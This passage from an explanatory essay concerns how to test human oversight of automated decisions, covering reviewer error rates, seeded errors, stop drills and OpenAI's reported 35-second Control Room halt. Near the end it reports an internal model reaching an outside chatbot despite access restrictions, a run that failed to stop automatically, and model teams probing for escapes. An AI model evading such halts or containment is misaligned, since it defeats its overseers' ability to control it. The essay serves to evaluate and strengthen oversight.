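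These results support an objection to binding overrides. If the system has to carry out every rejection, it also has to carry out the mistaken ones, and the final decisions may be worse than the model's own.

Whether this happens depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she rejects. If each rejection reverses the result, the error rate after review is

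*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term covers the errors she misses, and the second covers the errors she introduces. Review lowers the error rate only if *e* is greater than *f*/(*h* + *f*).

Suppose a reviewer rejects 60% of wrong refusals and 2% of correct ones. The threshold is then about 3.2%. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases, her review lowers the error rate to 3.9%. If the agency installs a model that is wrong in only 1% of cases, her review, at the same rejection rates, raises the error rate to 2.4%, because she has fewer errors to catch and more correct refusals to overturn.

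The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but they seldom are. With the better model, her review of 1,000 proposed refusals prevents six wrongful refusals and causes about twenty wrongful payments. The agency could still decide that the review is worthwhile, because a tenant who is wrongly refused may lose their home. On these figures, review does more good than harm if a wrongful refusal is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a wrongful payment.

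Making the override advisory would be a poor remedy. The system would have to identify which of Ms Weber's rejections were mistaken, and it would probably rely on the same model whose refusals she had rejected. The agency can instead send doubtful rejections to a second reviewer, so that a person still decides. It can also stop asking people to review decisions where their review does more harm than good, provided that the law allows this and the agency no longer claims that a person makes those decisions.

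### Who takes the blame?

Some critics think that ineffective reviewers are useful to the organisations that employ them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, drawing on accidents in aviation and nuclear power. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame when a system they had little control over fails, which protects the system and its makers.

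In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. As a result, he argued, the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility onto frontline staff. Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight.

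The reviewer confirms 400 refusals a day, at 54 seconds each. If one leads to a wrongful eviction, the decision record contains her name, although a manager set her workload. A binding gate can make this worse for her, because the agency can truthfully say that no refusal goes out unless she agrees.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. But they think oversight can work if an organisation designs it deliberately. The organisation has to choose and train suitable people, and give them enough time, clear responsibilities, and tools that show when the AI is uncertain or drifting.

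They would also divide the work among several people. In their radiology example, one person corrects individual reports while others watch for changes in the AI's performance over many cases. Such monitoring could have helped in the heart-sound experiment. A physician who hears ten recordings may not realise that the AI has failed, but a hospital that compares thousands of AI answers with later diagnoses would probably notice quickly.

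Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that employers could rotate reviewers before their attention fades, teach them to recognise fatigue, and make sure they keep practising the underlying task. They suggest that developers could add deliberate pauses at important points.

People have also corrected machines. An article in The Parliament Magazine mentions drivers who took over from autonomous cars in danger and child-welfare workers who corrected mistaken algorithmic advice. It also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

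The reply to Green and Elish is plausible, but it is mostly a list of things to try. Cognitive forcing was on many such lists, and it failed in the heart-sound experiment. An organisation that says its reviewers are effective needs to measure their performance in their actual work, which is close to what Green asked for.

### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing oversight under the EU's AI Act. One is a checklist, in which an auditor turns Article 14 into questions, such as whether the overseer knows that people tend to trust AI outputs too much, whether she has had adequate training in the system's capacities and limits, and whether there is a stop button.

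The alternative is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set period and researchers measure whether the overseers detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the outputs they should.

A checklist costs little and will reveal a missing stop button. But the agency could answer "yes" to all three questions about the reviewer who has 54 seconds for each claim. An experiment would reveal her difficulty, but it requires someone who can design it, and the results may not apply to another office. The agency might also have to repeat it after each software update or staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result.

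It seems more useful to use checklists and experiments for different questions. A checklist suits questions about the reviewer's access and authority, such as whether she can open the claimant's file or needs her manager's consent to reject a refusal. Finding out what she notices and does requires an experiment, even if the checklist answers are good. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, particularly if the operator only has to justify it afterwards.

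One difficulty with experiments is that somebody has to know the right answer. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss an AI system that ranks job applicants. The developer and the employer may define fairness differently, so it may be unclear whether a reviewer who accepted a ranking made a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier think that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove automation bias. That is probably right for past decisions on which people disagree, but for future decisions a tester can use outputs she already knows are wrong.

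### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that a tester places among real outputs to see whether the reviewer catches it. Airport security has used this method, called threat image projection, for decades. While a screener checks X-ray images of passengers' bags, the software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, a knife or a bomb to one of them. After she flags the bag or lets it through, she learns that the object was a test and whether she caught it. Her supervisors can follow her detection rate, and she gets regular practice at finding objects that almost never appear in real luggage.

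Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, recommends the same for any executive who reports human oversight as a safeguard: seed known errors, measure how many the reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must defer. In the benefits office, a test could work like this:

1. A tester collects old claims that the office should have paid, as an appeal or a careful second review later established.
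2. She attaches a refusal with a plausible but false reason to each, and mixes them with the day's real proposals.
3. The reviewers know that the office runs such tests, but they can't tell which claims are tests.
4. The enforcement point has a list of the seeded claims and never sends a letter for one, even if a reviewer confirms the refusal.
5. At the end of the day, the software shows each reviewer which errors she caught and which she missed.

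The fourth step adds an exception to the gate, but the exception is safe because it can only block letters. The fifth step gives reviewers the feedback that the professionals in the hiring and lending experiment said they lacked. At six minutes each, 50 seeded claims take five hours to review, so the office has to weigh the benefit of the test against the delay for real claimants.

The result depends heavily on which errors the tester chooses. If the false reasons are absurd, everyone will catch them and the office will look excellent. The seeded errors should resemble those the model makes, including subtle ones. An outsider who doubts the office's figures should be able to choose some of the errors.

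The number of seeded errors also matters, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a laboratory experiment that the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, volunteers searched cluttered images for target objects. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If 1% of the model's refusals are wrong and the tester raises this to 6%, reviewers may become more alert than usual, and their score would then overstate how well they normally review. Seeding errors permanently, as airports do, can avoid this by making the test conditions the normal ones.

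### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are seeded errors.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors rejected, of 50 | 30 (60%) | 2 (4%) |
| Other outputs rejected, of 950 | 19 (2%) | 47 (4.9%) |
| Total overrides | 49 | 49 |
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | about 2.3 | about 0 |

Both reviewers override 4.9% of the outputs, so they look the same in a monthly report that gives only the override rate. But the first reviewer finds most of the errors, while the second rejects wrong outputs no more often than right ones.

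The last row uses a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals. The theory supposes that each output gives the reviewer some impression of being wrong, and that she rejects it if this impression passes her threshold. Wrong outputs tend to give a stronger impression than correct ones, though the two overlap. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the average impressions of the two groups, in standard deviations:

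*d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

As before, *h* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and *f* is the share of correct outputs that she rejects. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(98%) is about 2.05. For the first reviewer, *d*′ is 0.25 − (−2.05), or about 2.3. For the second, it is −1.75 − (−1.65), or about −0.1, but there are too few errors to distinguish this from zero.

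Fifty seeded errors are enough to show that these two reviewers differ, but too few to measure either one's detection rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 74% for the first reviewer and from about 0.5% to 14% for the second. With intervals this wide, the office shouldn't rank two reviewers who caught 30 and 27 of the errors.

The 950 other outputs may also contain real errors. If ten of the first reviewer's 19 rejections were justified, she is better than her score suggests. A senior colleague should therefore reread the rejections and a sample of the approvals. A reviewer with a high *d*′ can still miss too many errors. The first reviewer misses 40% of them, and if wrongful refusals do serious harm, the office might ask her to reject more readily and accept more false alarms.

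The same measure gives a rough idea of the Claude Code results. If Anthropic's testers had rejected 3% of harmless commands, as ordinary users do with prompts in general, their *d*′ would have been about 0.8. They would have noticed something, but not much. (The two figures come from different groups of people, so this is only an illustration.)

Every operator has an override rate, but managers can manipulate it. If they know that outsiders look at this number, they can tell their staff to reject one case in twenty, and staff who pick these cases at random will perform like the second reviewer. A court like the one in the Uber case might still be impressed that reviewers sometimes disagree with the software.

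### Stop drills

Seeded errors test whether the reviewer catches mistakes, but they don't show whether her rejection has any effect, because the office blocks the seeded letters regardless. Logs of refusals she confirmed don't show this either, so the override mechanism needs a separate test with dummy cases that the software treats as real.

A stop drill is a planned use of the override in which the tester records how long it took to work and whether it failed. In the benefits office, the dummy claims could belong to invented people whose letters go to the tester's own address. She would try several situations:

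- The reviewer rejects a refusal, and the tester waits to see whether a letter arrives.
- The reviewer does nothing, and the tester checks that the claim stays open.
- The reviewer rejects a refusal, and the model proposes it again the next day.
- The connection fails just as the reviewer clicks.

The number of drills limits what the results can show. If the override fails with probability *p* each time, independently of other attempts, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* drills is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is about 4.9%. After 300 drills without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 drills without a failure. If one of the 300 drills failed, the tester could say only that the rate is below about 1.6%.

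These figures hold only if the drills resemble real use. Three hundred drills on one quiet afternoon mostly test the same machine under the same conditions, and they could all succeed even if the override fails whenever the office is busy. Spreading the drills over different hours, reviewers and kinds of claim, without warning the engineers, makes for a better test. Drills run before a major software update provide little evidence about the new version.

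Similarly, the tester should report the slowest drills as well as the average delay. If 299 drills take one second each and one takes an hour, the average is only 13 seconds, but one letter in 300 could go out long after the reviewer stopped it.

Multiplying the results of the two tests, the reviewer's detection rate and the mechanism's reliability, gives the chance that the office stops a wrong refusal. If the mechanism works 99% of the time, that chance is about 59% for the first reviewer (60% × 99%) and about 4% for the second. Making the mechanism perfect would add about half a percentage point for the first reviewer and almost nothing for the second, so the money would be better spent on improving the reviewing.

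### OpenAI's 35-second halt

In November 2026, OpenAI published a figure of the kind that a stop drill measures. Its Control Room system can halt any job on its research computers. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), each job gets a number, and whenever the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. A job stops receiving output at most 35 seconds after an order to stop. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions that helps the system handle the volume of requests. The design is fail-closed, meaning that every request fails if Control Room itself is unavailable.

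The halt works even if the research job doesn't respond to the order. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the job's own program may keep running, but it can't get more output from a model through the controlled system. It makes sense to enforce the halt there, because few programs run the models, whereas researchers often change the code of their jobs.

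The 35 seconds don't include the time staff take to decide to stop a run. In September, an internal research model reached an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began to look at it three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that OpenAI said there had been confusion about whether the run should have been stopped.

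Once somebody gave the order, Control Room could have shortened the last step to 35 seconds, but it wouldn't have resolved the confusion, which may have taken up much of the time. The published figure is measured from when Control Room receives the order, and OpenAI hasn't said how long it usually takes to get from an alert to an order. The order also doesn't have to come from a person, because the monitoring system is a model that can send one.

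Thirty-five seconds may be short or long, depending on the job. An agent that takes 200 actions a minute could take more than 100 in that time. In a training run that lasts weeks, 35 seconds hardly matters unless the model is doing something irreversible at that moment.

OpenAI continually tests some of its safeguards. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of its strongest models that try to reach the internet or escape their restrictions. Diario TI adds that the company searches for model-running software that isn't connected to Control Room. But no outsider has confirmed the 35-second figure, and CIOL points out that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often it has used the halt or how many false alerts have triggered one.

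To check the claim, an outsider would need to start her own jobs on OpenAI's research computers, order halts at times she chose, and record on her own clock when the last output arrived. She would need to run some of these drills under heavy load and some with Control Room switched off. She would also want the results of the company's own drills, including the failures, and the time between the alert and the halt order in real incidents.

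The hardest thing to obtain would be a complete list of the machines that can run a model. A list from OpenAI might omit a machine that the company's own searches had missed, so she would have to check it against something else, such as an inventory of the chips in the data centre. If none of 300 varied drills then produced output after 35 seconds, she could put the failure rate below about 1% for the machines on her list.
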